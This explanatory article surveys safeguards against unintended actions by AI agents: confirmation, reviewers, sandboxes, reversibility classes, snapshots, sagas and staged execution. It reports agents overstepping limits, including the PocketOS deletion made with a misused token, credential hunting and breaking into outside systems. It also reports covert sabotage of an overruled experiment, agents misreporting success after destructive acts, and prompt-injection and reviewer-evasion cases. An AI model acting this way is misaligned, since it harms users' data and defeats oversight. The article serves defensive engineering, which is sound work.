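# Safeguards against unintended actions by AI agents: confirmation, enforced limits, undo, shutdown and limits on self-replication

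## What an AI agent does, and how it comes to do things nobody wanted

An AI agent is a language model that has access to tools and works towards a goal over many steps with little human input. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. Tools let it run commands, edit files, send messages or call web services, so it can repair a program, move money or delete a database. Agents that write software are the largest group so far, and products such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor have millions of users.

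An agent sometimes does something that the person or organisation it works for did not authorise and would not have approved. Such an unintended action can be as minor as editing the wrong file or as serious as deleting a company's records. A safeguard is any mechanism that prevents or stops unintended actions, or repairs the damage they cause. Developers have proposed and built many: requiring a person to confirm risky steps, having a second model check each action, limiting which systems the agent can reach, keeping its changes reversible, letting its operators shut it down, and preventing it from copying itself.

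### The agent loop

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a login page rejects correct passwords, and to fix it. The instruction goes to the harness, the ordinary software around the model, which passes it to the model along with descriptions of the available tools. These tools can read a file, edit a file, or run a command on the computer. The model replies with text, part of which is a tool call, a request in a fixed format to do one thing, such as read the file that handles logins.

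The model cannot open that file. The harness receives the request, checks it against whatever rules it has, opens the file and adds the contents to the text the model gets next. The model then produces another tool call, perhaps an edit, and another to run the program's tests. Two tests fail, the harness returns the error messages, and the model proposes a different edit. The loop ends when the task is finished or the developer stops it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a session can run to hundreds of rounds. The agent usually operates with the user's own privileges, so it can generally delete any file the developer could.

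Because the harness carries out the actions, engineers can put a check there that works regardless of what the model outputs. But the model's only information about the effects of its actions is what the harness sends back. If a command prints a success message and also destroys a folder, the model may receive only the success message in the next round. In one case that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent reported "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file.

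### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. ("Production" means the live system that customers depend on; "staging" is a separate environment for trying out changes.) The company's founder, Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day, blaming both the maker of the agent and the hosting company, Railway. Railway replied in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both accounts are first-hand, but each side had a reputation to protect, so the points they agree on deserve the most trust.

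The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine job in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. Instead of reporting the problem, it tried to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage on Railway's servers. This required an access token, a string of characters that proves to a service that the sender has permission. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave authority over the whole Railway account. The agent sent one request, and Railway's system immediately deleted the volume, which held the live data, along with the backups attached to it. By Crane's count, the deletion took nine seconds.

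That speed is not unusual. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A person watching the screen has little chance of stepping in.

Crane wrote that Railway offers no way to limit what a token can do. Abdelwahab listed several narrower kinds, down to a single project and environment, but conceded that the choice was not obvious when creating a token and that the easiest path produced one with more access than the work required. Neither disputes that this token gave access to everything, or that a deletion requested by a program ran immediately, without confirmation. When a person made the same deletion on Railway's website, it could be undone for 48 hours.

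Crane wrote his account before the data was recovered, when the newest backup he could use was three months old. PocketOS restored that backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while renters waited at the counter. But Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway also confirmed the restoration to Live Science for *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The deletion therefore disrupted a number of small businesses for a weekend but did not cause the permanent loss Crane had feared.

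The best-known part of the case is the agent's "confession", which it wrote when Crane asked for an explanation. It listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of what went on at the time, because a model asked to explain itself afterward generates a plausible answer from the conversation in front of it. The record of what the agent did is a better guide. Anthropic made a related error in July 2026, when it reported that its Claude models had attacked real computer systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model said.

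The confession includes the wording of one of the rules in force, which prohibited destructive *git* commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code. The agent made this deletion through a request to a hosting company, not a git command, so the rule covered it only if the model interpreted the rule broadly. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the systems the agent calls should enforce the rules.

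### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published a month before the PocketOS deletion, gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

One is overeagerness, in which the agent works on the user's actual goal but goes further than the user would approve. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other tokens it could use. Such behaviour has continued. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, among other cases. Some of the cases involved US government websites, and Anthropic rated the real-world impact as minimal.

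In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect, for instance by treating a shared resource as a test copy. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete a file named "~". On many systems the tilde also stands for the user's home directory, and the agent deleted that directory.

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, and these redirect it from the user's task. Security researchers have shown that an agent reading a web page can follow hidden text and leak the user's secrets, and the user may never notice.

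The remaining cause is a misaligned model, which in Anthropic's usage here means an agent pursuing a goal of its own. The clearest examples come from simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a fictional research project where the agent had objected to an experiment and the project lead had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and interfered but told the team in another 8. Ten of the other eleven models showed no covert sabotage in 200 runs, though many interfered openly. The figures do not predict how often this would happen at a real company, because the researchers looked for scenarios that produce such failures and Gemini's output mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

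In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not see this fourth cause in practice. Its September assessment covered four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned, citing recklessness and a bias towards reading evidence in whatever way let the task continue, but it found no goals beyond the assigned task. By the March definition, these incidents look more like extreme overeagerness. An agent can break into a stranger's database without having aims of its own, and the line between the two causes is blurry.

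In the PocketOS incident, the agent was overeager and also made an honest mistake. Its actions show the overeagerness, since nobody had asked for a deletion and it used a credential meant for something else. The evidence that it mistook a live volume for a staging one is mainly its own later explanation, though this fits everything else in both accounts. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions hidden instructions or any sign of a separate goal.

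### Who or what fails: 290 reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. The reports covered 13 harnesses. Most (205) came from issue pages on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses, meaning flaws with no demonstrated impact. They analysed 100 reports by hand to settle the categories, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

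| Where the cause lay | Reports | Kinds of failure (reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130); instructions not followed (56); prompt injection (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Guardrail failed (147); policy too rigid (130) |
| User | 105 | Approved everything automatically (80); approval request uninformative (31) |

The counts overlap because most accidents need more than one failure. Added up, the three groups come to 491, or about 1.7 per report.

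Among the wrong actions, the model pursued the wrong goal in 76 reports, went beyond the scope of the task in 50 and misused a tool in 27. The reports of instructions not followed include 38 in which the model ignored an instruction it still had in its context. They also include 28 in which the harness had lost the instruction while condensing a long session to save space, a problem that a better model would not fix.

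On the harness side, the most frequent guardrail failure (77 reports) was that rules governing the harness's own file tools did not apply to commands the agent ran through the operating system. Filters on those commands failed in another 52, largely because they check a command's wording and cannot determine what it will do to the files. Some rigid policies were permissive and allowed the harm directly, while strict ones blocked so much ordinary work that users switched them off. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. The 80 cases of automatic approval have a similar cause in approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as requests pile up.

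These numbers describe reported problems, but they cannot show how often agents cause damage, because nobody reports uneventful sessions. The harness share is probably somewhat inflated, because a "weakness" without a victim will usually be a software flaw. Even so, the study supports Crane's view that the model is only part of the problem. It also shows how important recovery is. Among harmful cases with a known outcome, 40 percent were partly or wholly unrecoverable, and in 68 percent of cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

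### Where a safeguard can act

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing defences by when they intervene: before planning, at the tool call, during execution, before effects are released, and afterwards. Early checks can prevent damage but have little information to work with, while late checks can examine what the agent actually did, though the damage may by then be permanent. PocketOS is a test case for each.

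Before an agent plans, developers can train the model or give it rules. PocketOS had rules against guessing and destructive commands, but the deletion happened anyway.

At the tool call, a person or an automated reviewer (a separate model that allows or blocks actions) can refuse a request before the harness runs it. In the PocketOS case, a reviewer could have refused either the search for a token or the deletion. The reviewer in Claude Code has default rules against both scanning for usable credentials and causing irreversible loss. A reviewer can still lack the evidence it needs. Claude Code's, for instance, is given the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results that the tools return. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that reads error logs containing a secret key, summarises them and posts the summary to a team channel. Each step looks routine, but together they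 leak the key. The PocketOS deletion could be identified from a single request, which named a volume to delete.

During execution, the surrounding systems can limit what a command can touch, whether or not anyone recognises the action as dangerous. A sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and networks, could have kept the agent from reading the unrelated file or from contacting Railway. If the token had been valid only for staging, Railway's own system would have refused the request.

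A system can accept an action but delay its effects. Railway's website already did this with its 48-hour window. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so applying the same window to requests from programs would probably have reduced the incident to a brief outage. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that change on 1 May.

Afterwards, only repair remains. This is the one place where a safeguard worked for PocketOS, and it took until the Monday.

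### Miss rate and false-alarm rate

Any check that sorts actions into allowed and blocked can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions it allows. Its false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Engineers can always improve one rate by making the other worse. For example, a check that blocks every action has a miss rate of zero, but it also prevents the agent from doing any useful work.

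Anthropic published both rates for the automated reviewer in Claude Code, using 52 real overeager actions and 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees. The rates correspond to the approximate counts below.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 43 | 9 | 52 | Miss rate: 9 / 52 = 17% |
| Harmless actions | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 | False-alarm rate: 40 / 10,000 = 0.4% |

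The miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 dangerous actions; the result is statistically compatible with a rate anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The two rows also come from separate collections, so the table does not show how common dangerous actions are in daily use, which affects how many are missed and what share of alarms are false. If, for illustration, 10 in every 10,000 tool calls were dangerous, the reviewer would stop about eight of them and miss about two. It would also block about 40 harmless calls, so five out of six alarms would be false. If agents made a hundred times as many calls and the miss rate stayed the same, the reviewer would let through about 170 dangerous actions.

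## Which actions cannot be undone, and what can be restored

When a dangerous action gets past every check, the damage depends largely on whether someone can reverse it. If an agent deletes a folder, a user who can restore it with one command loses only a minute, but no later safeguard helps if the folder held the only copy of ten years of photographs. To tell these cases apart before the agent acts, developers need a definition of reversibility that also works in difficult cases.

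### What makes an action reversible

Automated planning, the field in which programs work out sequences of actions that reach a goal, has an exact definition of a reversible action. In STRIPS, a standard notation, a state is the set of facts true at one moment, such as "the file exists" and "a backup exists". An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and it adds some facts and removes others. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, call an action reversible if a sequence of other actions, the reverse plan, can restore the state from before it ran.

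The formal definition uses a set of states, S. An action is uniformly S-reversible if, whichever state in S it runs from, the same sequence of actions restores that state. Deleting a file is uniformly S-reversible if every state in S has a backup, because copying the backup back always works, but it is not if even one state lacks a backup. Whether a deletion is reversible therefore depends on what else is true at the time.

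An action that can be undone from every starting state is still not uniformly reversible if no single sequence of steps works for all of them. Suppose a command switches a setting off, whether or not it was on before. Undoing the command means switching the setting back on if it was on before, and doing nothing if it was already off. The two cases look identical after the command has run, so an agent can choose correctly only if it has a record of the earlier setting. This is why most undo systems begin by saving a copy of the state.

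Finding a reverse plan can be hard even with a complete description of the world, which agents don't have. Deciding whether an action has a reasonably short reverse plan that works from every state is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

The planning definition is also too broad for practical use, because it counts an action as reversible if any sequence of steps restores the earlier state, no matter how slow or expensive the steps are or who is able to take them. A more useful rule is that an action is irreversible if no available sequence of steps restores the earlier state without unacceptable delay or expense.

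### Measuring how much an action closes off

A yes-or-no definition of irreversibility treats losing one file the same as losing a whole disk. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed a graded measure for agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. The measure penalises an agent for closing off states that it could otherwise have reached.

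Reachability, written R(x; y), expresses how easily an agent in state x can get to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if there is no route. In a predictable environment, each step of the shortest route multiplies it by a discount factor, here 0.9. The penalty for being in state s instead of a baseline state s′ is the average loss of reachability over all states x:

d(s; s′) = (1 / number of states) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

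The "max" keeps gains in reachability from cancelling losses.

Suppose a world has three states. In *Safe*, the data and a separate backup both exist. In *Deleted*, only the backup remains, and one step restores the data. In *Gone*, both are permanently lost. In one step, the agent can move from *Safe* to *Deleted* or *Gone*, or from *Deleted* to *Gone*.

| Reachability from | to Safe | to Deleted | to Gone | Penalty compared with Safe |
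|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Deleted | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | (0.1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.03 |
| Gone | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1 + 0.9 + 0) / 3 = 0.63 |

The penalty for destroying the backup as well is 19 times the penalty for deleting the data alone. Without discounting, the penalty would be 0 for deleting the data alone and 0.67 for also destroying the backup, so the small penalty for *Deleted* reflects the step needed to restore the data.

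Krakovna and colleagues multiply the penalty by a weight and subtract the result from the reward for the task. With a suitable weight, an agent making an omelette still breaks the eggs because the reward outweighs the penalty, but an agent crossing a room walks around a vase. A simpler penalty, based only on how hard it is to return to the baseline, reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that had broken one vase would receive no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

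The choice of baseline is just as important. If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent has a reason to stop people from changing anything. In one of the paper's small simulated worlds, such an agent takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may rescue a vase, collect the reward and then put the vase back where it will break. The version that avoided both behaviours compares each action with doing nothing at that step, and also accounts for delayed effects.

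The measure is hard to apply to a working computer, which has too many states to list. It also gives every state equal weight, although losing one customer database would be worse for a company than losing a thousand cached images. The same paper discusses a variant that compares how well the agent could still pursue a range of goals, but someone has to choose those goals.

### Sorting tools into five classes

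*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives each tool a label. Its registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

| Class | Test | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Exact restoration is possible | Act, then notify | 31 |
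| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or spend from an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction, or anything else nobody can recall or compensate | Never without explicit authorisation | 115 |

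Restoring the exact earlier state requires a full, accessible record of it. The person or organization the agent works for must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log that lists every edit to a customer record may meet the first requirement but not the other two.

A tool's starting class reflects the broadest effect it can have. The software then checks the details of each call against a series of rules, and the first rule that matches can assign a lower class. Such a rule has to recognise a specific safe form, because a call without alarming words may still be unsafe. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT, which normally reads data, can trigger functions that change it. Unknown tools go into R4. Except for disclosures, an operator can also lower a class by arranging for a backup of the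 existing state before each call, but the original class applies unless the software receives confirmation that the backup exists.

Only the labels for individual tools are in much doubt. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with help from AI, and Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry and 67 were higher. Many of the differences depended on whether an outsider might have noticed the change and who would have to perform the recovery. The count of 115 tools in R4 is therefore a rough estimate, and if the review is right, the registry's ratings are too lenient. The count also does not show how often agents use these tools.

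### Irreversible, high-stakes, outward-facing, expensive

These four properties are distinct, though people often treat them as one. Deleting a scratch file that has no copy is irreversible but unimportant. Switching off a shop's checkout is high-stakes even though one command switches it on again, because the sales lost in the meantime are not recovered. Reserving a hotel room with free cancellation reaches another company's systems but is easy to reverse, while wiping a local disk may be permanent even though it affects no outside system.

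Repair can be possible but ruinous. A planner would count even rebuilding PocketOS's bookings by hand as a way to restore the earlier state. The rule about acceptable cost exists for such cases. A check for reversibility therefore cannot replace a check for severity or permission, and Waghmare and Sufi make the same point about their classes.

### Five hard cases

**Sent emails.** The registry classifies a message as irreversible when an agent deliberately delivers it to an outsider, even if the agent can delete the stored copy. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, classifies a mistaken notification as compensable because a cancellation message can follow it. Either classification can be right, depending on the harm. A correction sent an hour later can repair nearly all the harm from an email that gave the wrong meeting time, but it can't undo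 the disclosure of a patient's diagnosis.

Changing a leaked password stops it from opening the account, but doesn't undo what an intruder did before the change. Anyone who learned the password can also still try it on other accounts where the owner uses it. In planning terms, the owner can remove the fact "this password opens the account" but not the fact "a stranger knows this password". The leak itself therefore belongs in R4, though quick action can make it nearly harmless.

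**When a volume holds its own backups**, deleting the volume also destroys the backups needed to restore it. An inventory taken a minute before the deletion would have listed the data as safely backed up, even though those backups would not survive the deletion. In hindsight, the PocketOS deletion belongs in R3, because only the hosting company could restore the data. But the agent had no way to know that the company held other copies, so R4 would have been the sensible label at the time.

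A **refund** is a new transaction that offsets the original payment without erasing it. Both appear on the statement, a fee may be lost, and the money may be unavailable for several days. The payment fits R2 if the seller has agreed to refunds and the fee is known, but not if the recipient is a stranger who can refuse, even if the payment service has a "refund" function.

Suppose that a company keeps two copies of its archive and an agent tidying up storage deletes one. This deletion is reversible because the other copy remains. Later the agent deletes the second copy with the same tool, and the archive is lost. A label attached to the tool gives both deletions the same class, but the set S in the planning definition distinguishes them because the second deletion began in a state without a backup.

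Disclosures can build up in the same way, as when an agent summarises logs containing a secret key and then posts the summary. As a partial remedy, Waghmare and Sufi move a call to R4 if the agent has already read data and the call could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded benchmark runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the responsible action. The rule would have paused all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing, and it added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. All 11 extra catches came from treating a request for a web page as a possible way to send data out, so the result supports that choice more than it supports tracking sequences in general.

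### Snapshots

Suppose an online bicycle shop uses an agent to process orders. The agent reserves a bicycle in the shop's stock database, charges the customer's card through a payment company, books a courier and then emails a confirmation. For one order, the courier booking fails because the courier does not serve the address. If the agent stops there, the customer has paid for a bicycle that will not arrive, and the shop cannot sell it to anyone else.

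The oldest form of undo is the snapshot, a copy of a system's state saved before the work began. Restoring that copy is called a rollback. If a shop sells a bicycle and then rolls back its database to before the sale, the bicycle is listed as available again, but the payment company's records don't change and the customer has still been charged.

The rollback can even lead to a second charge. If the snapshot includes the agent's own memory, the restored agent has no record of the first charge and may repeat it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents in current frameworks can repeat payments in this way. Ordinary software prevents duplicates by attaching a label to each request so that the receiving service recognises a repeat. But a language model writes its request afresh each time, so a label computed from the wording may not match. A log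 of external effects, stored where the rollback cannot change it, is a safer basis for deciding what to retry.

Restoring a snapshot also discards whatever other people have done since it was taken, so the state before the agent acted is the wrong one to restore if others have been working too. Waghmare and Sufi had software edit a file, then made a later edit to represent a colleague's work. Restoring the whole snapshot erased the colleague's edit in all eight tests. A more careful method removed only the software's edit in all four tests where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. In a test with git, the standard undo command removed a colleague's later commit from the branch and left the agent's mistaken one in place.

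The agent is also a poor choice to make the snapshot. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) sets out a reversible-execution principle in which a separate trusted process saves the affected state before a destructive step, so a compromised agent cannot skip the copy or tamper with the process that makes it. Fokou's implementation blocked 98.9 percent of 280 simulated attacks without blocking any harmless action, but that figure measures how well its checks refuse bad requests, not how well it restores saved state.

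Restoring an agent's memory does not undo what the agent did to outside systems. One agent, asked to contact a colleague through the company chat, renamed the account it was using to the colleague's name, and restoring its memory would not have changed the account name back. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that saves a version of an agent's long-term memory at every change, so a user can ask in plain language to go back to an earlier one. The system does not try to reverse effects on outside services. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. According to its annotations, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs, while in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

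### Rehearsing and holding back

The shop could have avoided the problem by learning about the courier earlier. A dry run reports what a step would do without changing anything. If the courier's system can check an address without taking a booking, the agent can run that check before charging the card. Dry runs take little effort and are underused, but they work only where a service offers a preview, and the result may be out of date by the time of the real request.

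Cordon, the system Chen and colleagues built, goes further and treats the whole task as one transaction, the database term for a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines the equivalent for agents as a bounded series of steps that commits (its effects become final) only if the task's conditions hold. Otherwise, the system rolls the effects back or compensates for them.

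Cordon sits where the harness would normally execute a tool call. When the agent changes a file, Cordon writes the change to a shadow copy, where the agent can see its edits while the real file stays unchanged. When the agent tries to send a message or call an outside service, the request waits in an outbox. Cordon also records which results fed into which later actions. At the end, it examines the changes, the requests and the links between them together, then either makes the local changes real and releases the requests, or discards everything.

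For the bicycle order, the reservation would go into the shadow copy and the other three steps into the outbox. If the final check found that the agent had no authority to charge this customer, Cordon would discard the order before anyone outside saw it. A refusal by the courier is harder to handle, because the courier receives the booking only after it is released from the outbox. By then the charge may already have gone through, and Cordon can only record the case for compensation. The agent also gets no replies while its requests are held, so it cannot include the courier's tracking number in the confirmation email.

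Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect, such as a leaked secret or a mass deletion. Cordon stopped all 45 before the effect became final, while stand-ins for existing kinds of defence stopped 14. The team designed the workflows around risks that become visible only across several steps, so the comparison favours systems that check more than one step. On two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. Average task time in the 45 workflows rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when a person approved every flagged request, and fell to 23.6 when the system rejected them, because rejected tasks ended early.

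The rollback tests are more persuasive, although they cover only five scripted failures, with three trials each. Cordon discarded the agent's changes in about four milliseconds, and work could resume correctly in all 15 trials. The usual git commands for restoring files left a median of 73 unwanted differences and passed none of the trials, largely because git does not restore files that it was not tracking. With an added command to remove untracked files, git passed 12 of the 15 trials. The remaining failures involved file permissions, which git did not restore.

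### Compensating actions

Once the payment has gone out, the shop needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets an effect the shop cannot erase. In 1987, database researchers described a method for this called the saga. A saga divides a long job into steps T₁ to Tₙ, each of which becomes final as soon as it finishes, and pairs every step with a compensating step, C₁ to Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order, from Cⱼ₋₁ back to C₁.

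In the bicycle order, T₃ fails, so the system runs C₂, which refunds the card, and then C₁, which releases the bicycle. The confirmation email never goes out. The compensating actions run in reverse order because later steps can depend on earlier ones. The shop should not sell the bicycle to someone else while it still holds the first customer's payment. It would be better for the agent to book the courier before charging the card, because the same failure would then affect only the shop's own stock. Steps without a compensating action, like the email, should come last.

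Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the method to groups of language-model agents. For every operation, the system stores the inputs, the result, the action that would offset it and the conditions under which that action works. It also keeps a graph of which operations depend on which, so if a flight booking fails, it cancels the hotel and train that went with it but not an unrelated reservation. Separate agents check the plan, because models are unreliable at finding their own errors. Chang and Geng report that SagaLLM kept to constraints and adapted to disruptions better than single models in planning scenarios, including a wedding and a Thanksgiving dinner. Such scenarios don't measure how often a real airline grants the refund that the plan depends on.

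STRATUS, a system of agents that repair faults in cloud services, uses a related method. It divides repairs into short transactions and keeps a stack of the actions taken, as Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *POLAR*. After each transaction it checks a single score for the severity of the fault, and an undo agent reverses the actions if the result is unacceptable. This suits cloud repair because most actions there change settings that the operator controls. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review that includes STRATUS among its examples, reports that evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

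Compensating actions usually don't restore the original state completely. Waghmare and Sufi found that creating a certain kind of database table and then deleting it left behind a new, empty internal table. The bicycle customer will see a charge and a refund, and may have gone overdrawn in between. Compensating actions can also fail. If the payment company is offline when the refund is due, the order is only half reversed, and a person at the shop has to finish reversing it.

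### Finding the way back before acting

Snapshots and sagas are used after something has gone wrong. Kang and colleagues built POLAR to look for a way to reverse an action before it runs, and to block actions that can't be reversed. A domain expert writes down how each tool can be reversed. POLAR combines these entries with the current state of the database to assemble a recovery path, which someone can inspect before approving the action.

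Each step of the path gets a score between 0 and 1. A step gets the full weight assigned by whoever wrote the entries if it has an exact inverse, or if it is reversible under a condition that currently holds, such as "before collection". A compensable step loses a fraction for what compensation fails to recover. Steps that permanently use something up or have effects outside the system score 0. The path takes the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses any path scoring below 0.80.

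With illustrative weights, reserving the bicycle scores 1, and a courier booking that the shop can cancel before collection scores 0.99. If the charge has a weight of 0.95 and a refund loses a tenth of the value, the charge scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The email scores 0. POLAR would allow the first three steps, because their lowest score is 0.855, and would refuse the email. It would not have predicted that the courier would decline the booking. Before the agent took the money, it would have confirmed that a refund was listed, without testing whether the refund would succeed.

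The test results are mixed. Kang and colleagues ran six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Task scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, four models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest got worse. Their simplified version of the saga approach, also tested, improved scores in 7 of the 18 combinations.

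POLAR treats irreversible actions as if they were unwanted, so in the shop it most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, even though customers had contacted the shop to arrange them. Another test casts doubt on how much the recovery paths help. With most of its entries switched off, POLAR refused nearly every change to airline bookings, yet the gain was 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. The weaker models may therefore have done better just because POLAR stopped them from acting. The scores also measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the main argument for POLAR is that it gives a reviewer a recovery path to inspect.

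### How rare rollback is

Few agent systems have any of these mechanisms. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. It found a rollback mechanism in 27 of them, or about 6 percent, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information.

The figure of 27 is approximate. When two coders independently labelled a sample, they agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as having rollback. The count also combines restoring an agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished job, and reversing an effect on the outside world, and Ding and colleagues consider the last of these rarer still. The works come from research on agents with lasting memory, so the share may differ among commercial products. But the gap is too wide to close by relabelling a few papers. More worryingly, none of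 the 27 works reports how often recovery succeeds, how much is lost or how long it takes, all of which database engineers routinely measure.

### Where other people's systems begin

One objection to these designs is that undo works best where it is least needed. A developer can restore files on a laptop, and probably already has copies in git. The harm people fear most involves money, messages and personal data, which pass into systems the developer does not control. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Cordon's guarantees cover only the operations it can observe and hold back, and every other design described here has a similar limit. There are three replies to this objection, and each deals with part of the problem.

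One response is delay, such as Railway's 48-hour window for deletions, which gives people longer to undo an action. It is the most dependable response because nobody has to recognise a dangerous action in advance. But the outside service has to offer the delay, and someone has to notice the mistake before the delay ends. People notice a missing database within minutes, but a wrong figure in a tax filing could go unnoticed for a year.

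Staging delays the point at which an action becomes irreversible. The sender can still delete an email in an outbox, and an agent can prepare a payment for release at the end of the day. This works for tasks whose external steps can wait until the end, but poorly when each step needs a result from the previous one, such as a courier's tracking number. Cordon blocks tools that cannot provide a description of their effects, or records them as outside its protection, so its coverage depends on how many tools can provide one.

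A person handles whatever remains, and to do that they need to know which effects are permanent. *Task-State Governance* proposes a rollback preview that marks the steps the system cannot reverse, so that people do not expect an "undo" button to reverse them.

The remainder was larger in the replay by Waghmare and Sufi than supporters of this arrangement tend to assume. The replay required approval for everything compensable or worse, and the 1,209 harmless runs produced 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 each. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had originally completed its task, only 119 would have finished without stopping to ask.

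## Asking a person to confirm

Each of those 1,904 requests is a confirmation, a pause in which a person must approve a proposed action before it runs. The pause can prevent an unintended action only if the person can see what the action will really do and judge whether it should happen, and if the harness then runs exactly what they approved.

Often the prompt doesn't show what an action will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks to build a program containing a malicious component. The user sees an ordinary build command, but the build also reads their private login key and changes their command-line settings, which they couldn't have learned by reading the prompt more carefully.

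In other cases the prompt is accurate, but the reason to refuse arose several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send. The user has allowed the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so someone who sees only this last request would see no reason to refuse.

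Software should ensure that the action a person approved is the one that runs. In the design by Hossain and colleagues, the confirmation prompt takes the tool, file and recipient from a trusted record, not from the agent's own description. If any of these change after the review, the system checks again. Otherwise a person could approve a message to a colleague and the agent could send it to somebody else.

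The harness also has to decide when to ask for confirmation, because models often fail to ask. In one test case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a model carried out an irreversible mass deletion and reported success without mentioning that it was permanent. Another model attempted a $5 million transfer, which failed only because the simulated account held $4,825.33. Telling an agent to ask is not enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an agent that began deleting messages from a safety researcher's real inbox even though she had instructed it to confirm before acting.

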